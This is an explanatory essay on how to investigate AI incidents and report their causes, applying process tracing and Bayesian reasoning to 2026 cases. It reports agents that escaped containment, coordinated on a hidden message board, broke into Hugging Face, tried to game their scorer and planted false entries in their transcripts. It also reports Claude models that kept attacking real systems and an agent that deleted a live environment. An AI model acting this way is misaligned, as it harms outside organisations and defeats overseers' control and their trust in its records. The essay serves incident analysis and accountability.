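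Public incident databases can't fill this gap because they rely mainly on news reports and voluntary submissions. For example, the AI Incident Database attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the chatbot's data. With better records, someone might have found out whether the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers caused the remarks.

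The records may also be gone by the time anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreements with some customers to store nothing. The researchers suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period, and longer if an investigation becomes necessary or the agent does risky work such as handling money.

### How access limits the answer

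Even if the records exist, an investigator may not be allowed to see them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that an investigator's access determines what they can conclude. In its example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody might have poisoned the training data, corrupted the assistant's document store or slipped instructions into its prompt. The developer might also have changed the model, or the checks on transactions might have been too weak.

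| Investigator | Access | What the investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | White-box: the model's weights and training data | Test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour |
| The financial firm | Grey-box: logs, prompts, document store, tool calls | Reconstruct the sequence and replay the parts it controls |
| An outside regulator | Black-box: inputs and outputs | Probe the assistant, or a substitute model, and infer a cause with low confidence |

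If the firm finds a corrupted entry in its document store, it can remove the entry, replay the conversation and see whether the bad advice disappears. If it finds nothing wrong in its own systems, it can only say that the cause probably lies in the model, not whether the cause was poisoned data or a recent update. A report of "no fault in our systems" therefore reflects the limits of what the firm could inspect as much as the cause of the incident.

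The assistant may also have changed by the time the regulator tests it. Developers can update a model without telling anyone, so a test in October may not involve the model that gave the advice in August. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this as an unsolved problem because outsiders have no standard way to verify which version they are testing. They also recommend first collecting the evidence that disappears fastest, such as the text in the model's context when it gave the advice.

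They expect white-box access to allow a "high-fidelity causal report". This is optimistic, because tools for reading activations did little to help AI investigators judge causes in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. A developer can run more experiments than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose from the answer. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes a reasonable compromise. The lab would quickly reach a preliminary conclusion but would not certify its own account as final. An independent evaluator would have secure access to the evidence and enough expertise to challenge the lab's interpretation.

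### METR's proposal and the EU's rules

On July 28, 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

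The investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how the models' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the "motives" behind the behaviour and where in training these came from, asking, for example, whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded similar behaviour and whether the company's planned fix would address the cause.

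METR asks for its investigators to be able to run all the models involved, recreate similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data. Finding 5,000 training tasks in which cheating earned a reward would show that the behaviour *could* have come from them. Retraining the model without those tasks would be an intervention, so if it then cheated less, that would be evidence that the tasks contributed to the behaviour. METR describes such ablations as helpful for more thorough investigations, but they would be expensive for a large model.

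A single incident has no control group. Investigators can partly solve this problem by rerunning the model in similar situations, which is much easier than recreating a flight after an aviation accident. The result is still a rate, though, and it applies to the incident only if the reruns resemble the incident.

METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, which is still fast compared with aviation. There may be far too many incidents to investigate each one fully. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had bypassed monitors or safeguards. Most reportedly came from internal safety testing and did no known harm. A company could examine a few thoroughly, plus a random sample of the rest to check that it isn't overlooking a pattern.

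AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB. The same Mother Jones article notes that in January 2025 the US government cut its Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents as well, but that access remains voluntary. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the terms of METR's work, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Insurers could add some pressure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

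The EU requires some causal analysis. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice describes what to include. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft, which called for the "chain of events" leading to the incident, as far as the company can reconstruct it, and a "root cause analysis". They complained that nobody had explained how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on. Under the final code of July 2025, which is a little more specific, companies should describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Although this is called a root cause analysis, it is closer to a list of contributing factors than to a search for one root cause. The code doesn't set a standard of proof for including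 a factor, whereas Australia does.

The Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning about the incident. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

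### Hoops and smoking guns

None of these frameworks includes a method for choosing between explanations once the records have been collected. Political scientists, who also study events that happen once, such as the outbreak of a war, use a method called process tracing. They work out what evidence each explanation would have left if it were true, then look for that evidence. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the tests used in process tracing.

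A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If a suspect committed a burglary in Leeds, he must have been in Leeds that night. Failing this test clears him, but passing it proves little, since many other people were in Leeds too. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would be very surprising under any other explanation, such as the stolen goods in his car. Finding them there nearly proves he did it, but their absence doesn't clear him, because he may have hidden them elsewhere.

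Most evidence is less decisive than either, and then it helps to use numbers. Here is an invented case. A manager tells an agent to share a confidential forecast with "the project group", and the agent emails it to a client. A company rule forbids sending confidential files outside without a manager's approval. Investigators consider three explanations:

- *Unclear instruction:* the agent took the manager's request as approval to include the client.
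- *Wrong address:* the agent meant to send the file to a colleague, but its contacts tool returned the client's address.
- *Disregard of the rule:* the agent knew that it had no approval to send the file to the client and sent it anyway.

Based on earlier incidents, they give these explanations probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They then find in the log that the agent opened the rule just before sending the file, and estimate how likely this would be under each explanation. An agent that thinks it has approval has little reason to look up the rule, so they choose 0.2. One that is sending a confidential file to a colleague might check a bit more often, say 0.3. One that knowingly breaks the rule must have learned about it, probably by opening it, so they choose 0.8.

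To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each prior probability by the matching likelihood and divide each product by the sum of the products, which is 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.35.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance it would open the rule | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Wrong address | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Disregard of the rule | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

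Disregard of the rule was the least likely explanation and is now the most likely, but its probability is still only 0.46. "The agent read the rule and then broke it" would describe the order of events accurately, but most readers would take it to mean that the agent knowingly broke the rule, which the investigators think is slightly less likely than not.

The result also depends on the priors. If the investigators had started with 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, unclear instruction would be the most probable cause, at 0.37, and disregard the least probable, at 0.27. There is some reason to give disregard a low prior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when researchers have looked further into worrying behaviour by AI models, they have mostly found benign explanations. It argues that a bad action alone isn't enough to conclude that a model is misaligned.

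### Finding the record that settles it

The investigators should now look for the record that would differ most between the explanations. One candidate is the log of the contacts tool. If the address was wrong, this log should show a request for the colleague and a reply with the client's address. Logs are sometimes incomplete, so suppose this mismatch has a 95% chance of appearing if the wrong-address explanation is true, and a 1% chance otherwise. Another candidate is the file's history. If the agent changed the file's label from "confidential" to "public" before sending it, that would be strong evidence that it disregarded the rule. Suppose an agent that disregards the rule would do this 30% of the time, and any other agent 1% of the time.

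| Further record | Unclear instruction | Wrong address | Disregard of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts log shows the mismatch | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Contacts log shows no mismatch | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Agent changed the label | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Agent left the label alone | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Each row adds one record to what the investigators already knew. The contacts log is a hoop test for the wrong-address explanation, which becomes very unlikely if the log shows no mismatch. In this case, a mismatch would also make the explanation nearly certain. A changed label in the file's history would establish disregard, but an unchanged one would lower the probability of disregard only from 0.46 to 0.37.

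If they can get only one of these records quickly, they should ask for the contacts log, because they currently estimate about a 25% chance that it will show a mismatch and about a 14% chance that the file's history will show a changed label. Real investigations also move back and forth between analyzing evidence and collecting more. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes how an analysis of engine performance may lead investigators to ask the manufacturer for more data.

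The likelihoods in this calculation are judgements, and two investigators may disagree about them, though writing them down at least shows where they disagree. The method also divides all the probability among the listed explanations. If a document in the project folder contained hidden instructions to email the client, none of the three explanations would be right, and the investigators couldn't tell this from the numbers. Records aren't always independent, either. The agent's written reasoning and its later apology may both repeat the same mistaken account, so counting them as two pieces of evidence would make the investigators too confident.

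Suppose the contacts log shows no mismatch and the label is unchanged. Disregard of the rule would then have a probability of about 0.52 as the cause, and an unclear instruction about 0.46. Both are well below Australia's 66% threshold. ICAO tells investigators in this position to state without hesitation that the cause is undetermined. They may name the most likely scenario with a suitable qualifier, but ICAO advises against listing possible causes. The advice against listing causes seems too strict for an AI incident. If the report omits the two remaining explanations, many readers will settle on the more dramatic one. Publishing both with their probabilities would show how close they are.

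The investigators can still recommend that the mail system require confirmation before an agent sends an attachment to an outside address. The system had no such check. If it had held the email until the manager confirmed it, the client would probably not have received the file under any of the three explanations. The missing check is therefore a contributing factor by the Australian definition, whatever the agent understood when it opened the rule.

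## What did the accounts of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident support?

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations after a short pause. One of them was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full capabilities.

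Some of the agents got past the containment and set up a message board. According to METR, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Agents also reached the internet, where they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, and about 700 took part in an attack on the company. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and, OpenAI later reported, downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol.

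Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

### The first statement

OpenAI (2026) called its July 21 findings preliminary but already gave a motive: "All evidence suggests that the models were hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". It also wrote that the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database.

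"Solution" can mean either the answers to the test or any way of passing it, and almost any kind of cheating would fit the second meaning. "All evidence" was premature, since OpenAI had made the connection only a day earlier and the agents' transcripts would take one person decades to read. The company published no transcripts or counts with the statement and mentioned no other explanation.

Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident and said the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). One of the open questions was how the model had rationalised its behaviour. On July 21, OpenAI could safely have written that the models were taking a cybersecurity test and had looked for material about it on Hugging Face, and that nobody had yet studied their reasoning closely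 enough to say why they went so far.

### Rogue or obedient?

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, but the company's statement doesn't contain it. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* collected other headlines. CNBC wrote that the models "broke out of training environment", although they were being evaluated, not trained. ABC7 wrote that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own", which is accurate if it means that no person directed the attack.

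Some writers also repeated the motive given for the hack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said in late July that the models had hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. The Decoder gave a similar motive and attributed it to OpenAI. Neither outlet could have checked the motive, because outside researchers didn't start reading the transcripts until July 29.

The accounts only partly support the opposite reading, that the AI just did what it was asked. OpenAI's statement describes an evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, with their usual refusals reduced. But METR found that the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents often wrote that they were going beyond these instructions. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another, after making the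 same point, wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts for such remarks, but it found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

The accounts are consistent with a weaker version of the "obedient" reading. Once agents reached the message board, other agents gave them assignments, which METR thinks they may have taken as instructions. An agent could therefore have been obeying another agent while disobeying OpenAI.

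"Rogue" is harder to assess because it has two meanings. The transcripts support the claim that agents broke limits they had themselves written about, but there is much weaker support for the claim that they were working against people for their own purposes. METR's scans found frequent reasoning about fooling automated checks and very little about hiding from humans, though some agents did put harmless-sounding descriptions on malicious code. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. Some agents also refused, including one quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) as saying "We won't" after calling the break-in "clearly unethical."

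### What were the agents looking for?

OpenAI and METR both published their full reports on August 26, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. The reports emphasised different motives. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a shortcut that gave them the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using the shortcut. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved its score.

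METR's evidence about motives comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. An AI analyst read their transcripts and tagged every reason it found for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
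| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the top two tags (97 + 89 − 100 = 86), so the tags alone give little reason to choose between OpenAI's motive and METR's. The analyst also picked a primary motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other runs for roughly 30%. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and considered the two motives hard to tell apart. If 16 of the 60 agents in the scorer group belonged in the other group, the other group would be larger, at 46 to 44.

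The second tag is also broader than "solutions". A record of another agent's run might contain an answer and might also show how the scorer had treated it. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find "prior agents' hidden logs for exact task" and added that even failed runs might contain new ideas.

Another problem is that all 100 agents had joined the attack. Interest in the scorer explains joining only if agents without that interest were less likely to join. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. METR could have tagged the few dozen that stayed out and compared them with the 100 that joined. If 97% of those that stayed out were also interested in the scorer, that interest would not explain who joined. The 100 agents arrived after others had shown that the attack worked, so they may also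 differ from the agents that started it.

The tags record the reasons agents wrote down, which may have affected their behavior as little as the sentences about survival did in the blackmail transcripts. METR couldn't test this by removing the written reasons and letting the model continue, because OpenAI had cut off access to the main model.

METR's view has better support in what the agents already had. An agent that can produce the correct flag has little reason to steal one. It might still want an example of a legitimate solution, but many agents had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Most of the board's activity between the evening of July 9 and the attack was also about making cheating look legitimate or tampering with the scoring.

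OpenAI's and METR's accounts conflict less than their summaries suggest. In its blog post of August 26, OpenAI called looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, but it also wrote that reasoning about the grader had kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. The two organizations still disagree about which motive mattered more, and unchecked labels from one hour are not enough to settle that. A fair summary is that most agents wanted to pass the test by cheating, and that many hoped Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked, what the answers were, or both.

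Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, was less careful in its short summary of METR's report. It called learning about the scorer the most common reason for joining, without mentioning the single hour or the unchecked AI labels.

The difference matters for prevention because better protection for the answers would have done little to stop an agent that was trying to study the scorer. Telling the agents that only the flag counted might have prevented much of the attack, although many would then have used the shortcut and passed by cheating. OpenAI could test this by running a new batch of agents in a properly isolated environment and telling half of them that only the flag counts.

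Neither motive fully explains why some agents gave up their own chances of success to help others. METR describes agents that ran risky experiments on their own tasks so that the rest could learn from the results. This fits poorly with the July description of models "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. But many of these agents expected the scorer to fail them anyway. One agreed to end its run early after writing that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero", so it may have had little to lose by helping.

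### Which of OpenAI's causal claims were tested?

OpenAI's technical report also explains what made the agents likely to behave like this. Its main claims rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved tasks drew agents to the message board | 22% of all tasks, but 93% of those discussed there | Association |
| More reasoning made agents likelier to take part | Participation rose with reasoning effort | An intervention, if OpenAI assigned effort independently of the task |
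| Training reinforced out-of-bounds probing | Probing rose during a training run, and some of it earned rewards | Association |
| Production prompts and tools make compromise rarer | A drop of up to more than 100-fold in preliminary tests | Intervention |
| Collaboration training led agents to improvise channels | Similar cases found in training | Stated as a belief |

The first claim has the most striking numbers. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. If agents discussed *D* different tasks on the board, then 0.93*D* came from these 198 and 0.07*D* from the other 700. Dividing the two rates gives

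(0.93*D* / 198) / (0.07*D* / 700) = 651 / 13.86 ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. The board can't have made the tasks unsolved, because they were unsolved already. Still, OpenAI did not choose at random which tasks would be unsolvable, and these tasks may differ from the others in more than difficulty. They may, for example, involve software that gives agents more reason to go looking for other versions online.

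Even if difficulty is the cause, it could work in two ways. An agent with an unsolvable task may turn to cheating because nothing else works. Or it may keep running after agents with easier tasks have finished, which gives it more time to come across the board. Replacing the unsolved tasks with long but solvable ones would help separate these explanations.

An unsolved task was also far from enough to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, at least about 4,400 had an unsolved task. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so at least 70% of the agents with unsolved tasks never did.

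The unsolved tasks aren't necessarily the impossible ones, either. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. That would be about 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks, well above the 198 unsolved ones. Perhaps models had passed some of the tasks that can't be exploited as intended by using other routes, which OpenAI's grader would have accepted.

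OpenAI chose how much reasoning each agent could do, so the evidence for the second claim is close to experimental. But the company doesn't explain how it matched effort levels to tasks, and if harder tasks got larger budgets, the effects of difficulty and effort would be mixed up. Participation would also rise with effort even if agents didn't change as they worked. An agent with a constant 1% chance per hour of finding the board has about a 10% chance of finding it in 10 hours and a 39% chance in 50. To show that long runs make agents more reckless, OpenAI would need to show that the *hourly* chance goes up.

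For the third claim, OpenAI used AI monitors to search old training records and found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to access. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Rewarded behaviour tends to become more common, so rewards like this are a plausible cause of what happened in July. But the increase comes from part of one training run. The model was presumably also getting better at hacking during that time, and a more skilled model might probe more even without being rewarded for it. OpenAI wrote in its blog post only that the reinforcement "may have contributed", which the evidence supports.

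In the same search, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat during training, while the rate of its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A writer could tell a simple story from either result, so the conclusion can depend heavily on which communications are counted.

The fourth claim has the strongest kind of evidence. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the prompt and harness that customers get. This shows that the setup makes a large difference, but not which part is responsible, because OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together. OpenAI also called the setup "ChatGPT" in one passage and "Codex", its coding agent, in another. It doesn't report the number of runs, the starting rate or which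 model it tested, and its phrase "can drop" suggests that the drop was sometimes smaller. If the tested model was not the restricted research model, applying the result to the research model still needs a separate argument.

Even a real 100-fold drop might not have prevented the incident. It would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent was enough to find the credentials and share them. But agents relied heavily on one another's discoveries, so with a nearly empty message board there might have been no attack at all. Testing agents one at a time can't show which of these would have happened.

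OpenAI also wrote that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It tested the monitors on records from the incident, so there is evidence that they would have detected the activity, although OpenAI had improved them with hindsight. The test does not show whether anyone would have stopped the agents. On June 27, responders followed up an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run and found agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

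OpenAI states the fifth claim as a belief, which is appropriate because the claim hasn't been tested. OpenAI had trained models to work together through an official tool, and it later found rare cases in training where agents without the tool improvised channels of their own. It "believes" that the improvising grew out of the collaboration training. To test this, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the collaboration tool and see whether it still improvises. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that the collaboration training might also explain why agents followed one another's requests.

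OpenAI was less careful in its summary, which described the incident as an "outlier scenario" produced by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. The technical report makes this doubtful. An attack on this scale may have been rare, but its ingredients appeared repeatedly. Agents had left each other messages since May and taken over the system behind the first message board in June, and on July 19 agents running a different internal model regained control of its replacement.

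The messages' role is also less certain than this summary implies. In one case, an agent hesitated because the task did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. The order of events suggests that the message influenced the first agent, but nobody has rerun that agent without it.

### What METR could see

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation. These covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the models' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, although METR had listed these questions in its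 own proposal for such investigations.

OpenAI also set the date range, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, so METR could say little about how the behaviour had developed. Because the range ended on July 13, METR could say nothing about the agents' later move into more of OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could read what agents had done, but they could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too. This meant they could not change one thing and run the model again. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

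OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private version, and METR had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. Readers trying to understand why that model behaved as it did would especially want this context. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what is noted in the report.

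Agents had planted false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The entries METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also had to rely on AI analysts to read most of the transcripts, and these analysts made mistakes.

METR's understanding changed greatly as it received more data. It began on July 29 with about 80 transcripts and soon had around 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After a second visit in early August, METR warned that these transcripts probably contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and estimated that they contained roughly 30%. For a third visit, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

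Until they had the fuller transcripts, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' large joint projects. The transcripts let them trace messages to their writers, and they found that it was a name. The agent that started the board had named itself PHASEONE followed by a number, after its task. A second agent with the same task took a similar name, inherited the first agent's notes and became a major organiser, sending about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods.

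The mistake could easily have led to a wrong explanation, because "phase one" suggests that the agents had agreed on a plan with more phases. The corrected reading points to one agent with a large budget that handed out work, while others argued, duplicated the work or ignored requests to wait. METR also learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully planted false entries in their transcripts, so a final report in early August would have missed this.

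### How independent was it?

One commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued that the report shouldn't be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time if it disliked the result. The commenter praised the investigators' work but wanted them to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has. Another commenter objected to the small team, the narrow questions and the decision to analyse the attack with a model that had taken part in it. Someone replied that OpenAI had at least invited the team back twice when its data proved insufficient.

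METR took no payment, though it accepted free computing credit. In a footnote, it says it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders into future investigations. It admits that these concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but stands by its substantive claims.

This is unusually frank, and it gives readers a reason to look for softened wording. OpenAI's influence didn't keep out every finding it might have preferred to omit. For example, the report says that agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and then joined it. However, readers can't compare the published version with the drafts.

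The agreed scope of METR's review probably affected the explanation more than the editing did. METR could check OpenAI's account of what the agents did and wrote between July 7 and July 13, and largely confirmed it. OpenAI's account of how training made the agents likely to act this way comes from records METR didn't examine, about a model METR couldn't run.

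## How should early, interested or disputed accounts be reported?

OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in a day after tracing it to its own agents, before anyone had read most of the transcripts. Many first accounts come this early and from a party with something to lose. Writers can't ignore these accounts, because that party often holds the only records. But they can say who is making the claim, what the source could have known, what the source gains if people believe it, and what nobody has examined yet.

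A claim from a source with an interest in the matter may be true, but the interest can make it less informative. Suppose a company would deny that its product was at fault in 95% of cases where the product was not at fault and 80% of cases where it was. A reader who initially sees a 50% chance that the product was not at fault should raise that to only 54% after hearing the denial. An admission that damages the company usually deserves more weight.

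### What "human error" leaves out

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this happened. Each model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden code. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment.

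News stories simplified this in opposite directions. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) used the image of an escape. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had said its models "broke out" of the test environment, but Anthropic had written that they went through an open path and that none deliberately tried to escape. An NPR story, BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, had the subheading "Human error led to Anthropic hacks", followed by one in which OpenAI's models "went rogue".

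Human error explains how Anthropic's models reached the internet. If someone had closed the connection, none of the six runs could have harmed a real company. But it doesn't explain what the models did when they encountered signs that their targets were real.

| Model | Runs | What it wrote about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The system was real (in all four runs) | Continued the attack |
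| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet | Decided it was in a simulation and published the software, which ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal research model | 1 | The machine it had broken into was real and had nothing to do with the test | Stopped |

The connection was open in every run, so it can't explain why one model stopped and another carried on. The model that stopped was the newest, and Anthropic thinks newer models may respond better, but it warns that these incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different task and saw different clues. A fairer test would give all three the same task and clues.

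One claim in Anthropic's analysis goes further than the reported details. Anthropic states that when a model recognised a system as real and kept going, it was because the model assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic reports such reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, and gives no reason for the other two.

It is also uncertain whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. The model wrote that it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for secure connections) and that the 2026 date on the systems proved they were staged. It may have believed this reasoning, or used it to justify something it would have done anyway. Anthropic could rerun the task with familiar certificates and an earlier date. If the model published the software just as often, those two clues probably weren't why it did so.

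Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This judgement suits a company that sells the models, and it appears in a list of differences between Anthropic's case and OpenAI's. Still, Anthropic had the full transcripts and volunteered the damaging fact that Opus 4.7 had continued. It was also discussing a review in which METR could read every transcript and run the models.

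A short report at the time could have said: "Anthropic says a setup mistake gave its models internet access. It also says one model kept attacking a company after writing that the target was real. Outside researchers have not yet checked this account."

### Did Kiro cause the outage, or did its user?

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI tool had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to the 13-hour outage.

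Amazon replied on February 20 that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. According to TechTarget, it also said that only one service in one of its 39 regions had gone down, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon didn't deny that an AI tool was involved, but called this a coincidence. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error, but said that in this case no person had.

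The two explanations are compatible. If Kiro deleted the environment, it could do so only because the access controls allowed it. Whether Kiro also mattered depends on what an engineer with the same permission would have done. Suppose engineers delete a live environment by mistake in 1 of 10,000 changes like this one, and Kiro does so in 1 of 100. Then there is at least a 99% chance that the outage wouldn't have happened if an engineer had made the change. If engineers also did so in 1 of 100, there would be no evidence that using Kiro made a difference. Amazon's statement that the outage *could* have happened with any tool is true in both cases.

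Amazon is best placed to find out, because it could give Kiro the same task many times in a copy of the environment, with the same permissions, and compare the results with its records of engineers' changes. But it sells both Kiro and the cloud service that failed, so it has two reasons to prefer "user error" as the explanation. The Financial Times' sources may have had interests too. Gizmodo reports that Amazon has pushed its staff to use Kiro, though many engineers would apparently prefer rival tools. Nobody outside the newspaper can tell whether the four people it spoke to were among them.

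The word "Confirms" in CRN's headline *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* presents a disputed claim as fact, as "admitted" did in coverage of the Replit agent. The article more accurately describes Amazon as "denying" a report.

The dispute widened in March over an internal Amazon document. According to reports cited by Fortune (2026), the document originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted that reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it. The deletion may have removed an embarrassing fact or corrected a mistake, and outsiders can't tell which from the deletion alone. The document also concerned a group of incidents, so it isn't direct evidence about the December incident.

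Until Amazon publishes Kiro's log and the permission settings, a writer can say that an AI agent reportedly deleted the environment, that Amazon blames the permissions, and that both the agent and the permissions may have contributed.

### A week of outages

Within about a week in mid-November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. Many people suspected a common cause. Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in history, according to The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*.

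The official explanations have little in common. The table draws on an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), and Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

| Organisation | Stated cause | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix, combined with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity | Microsoft says none |
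| FAA | A new router flooded the air traffic control network | None |
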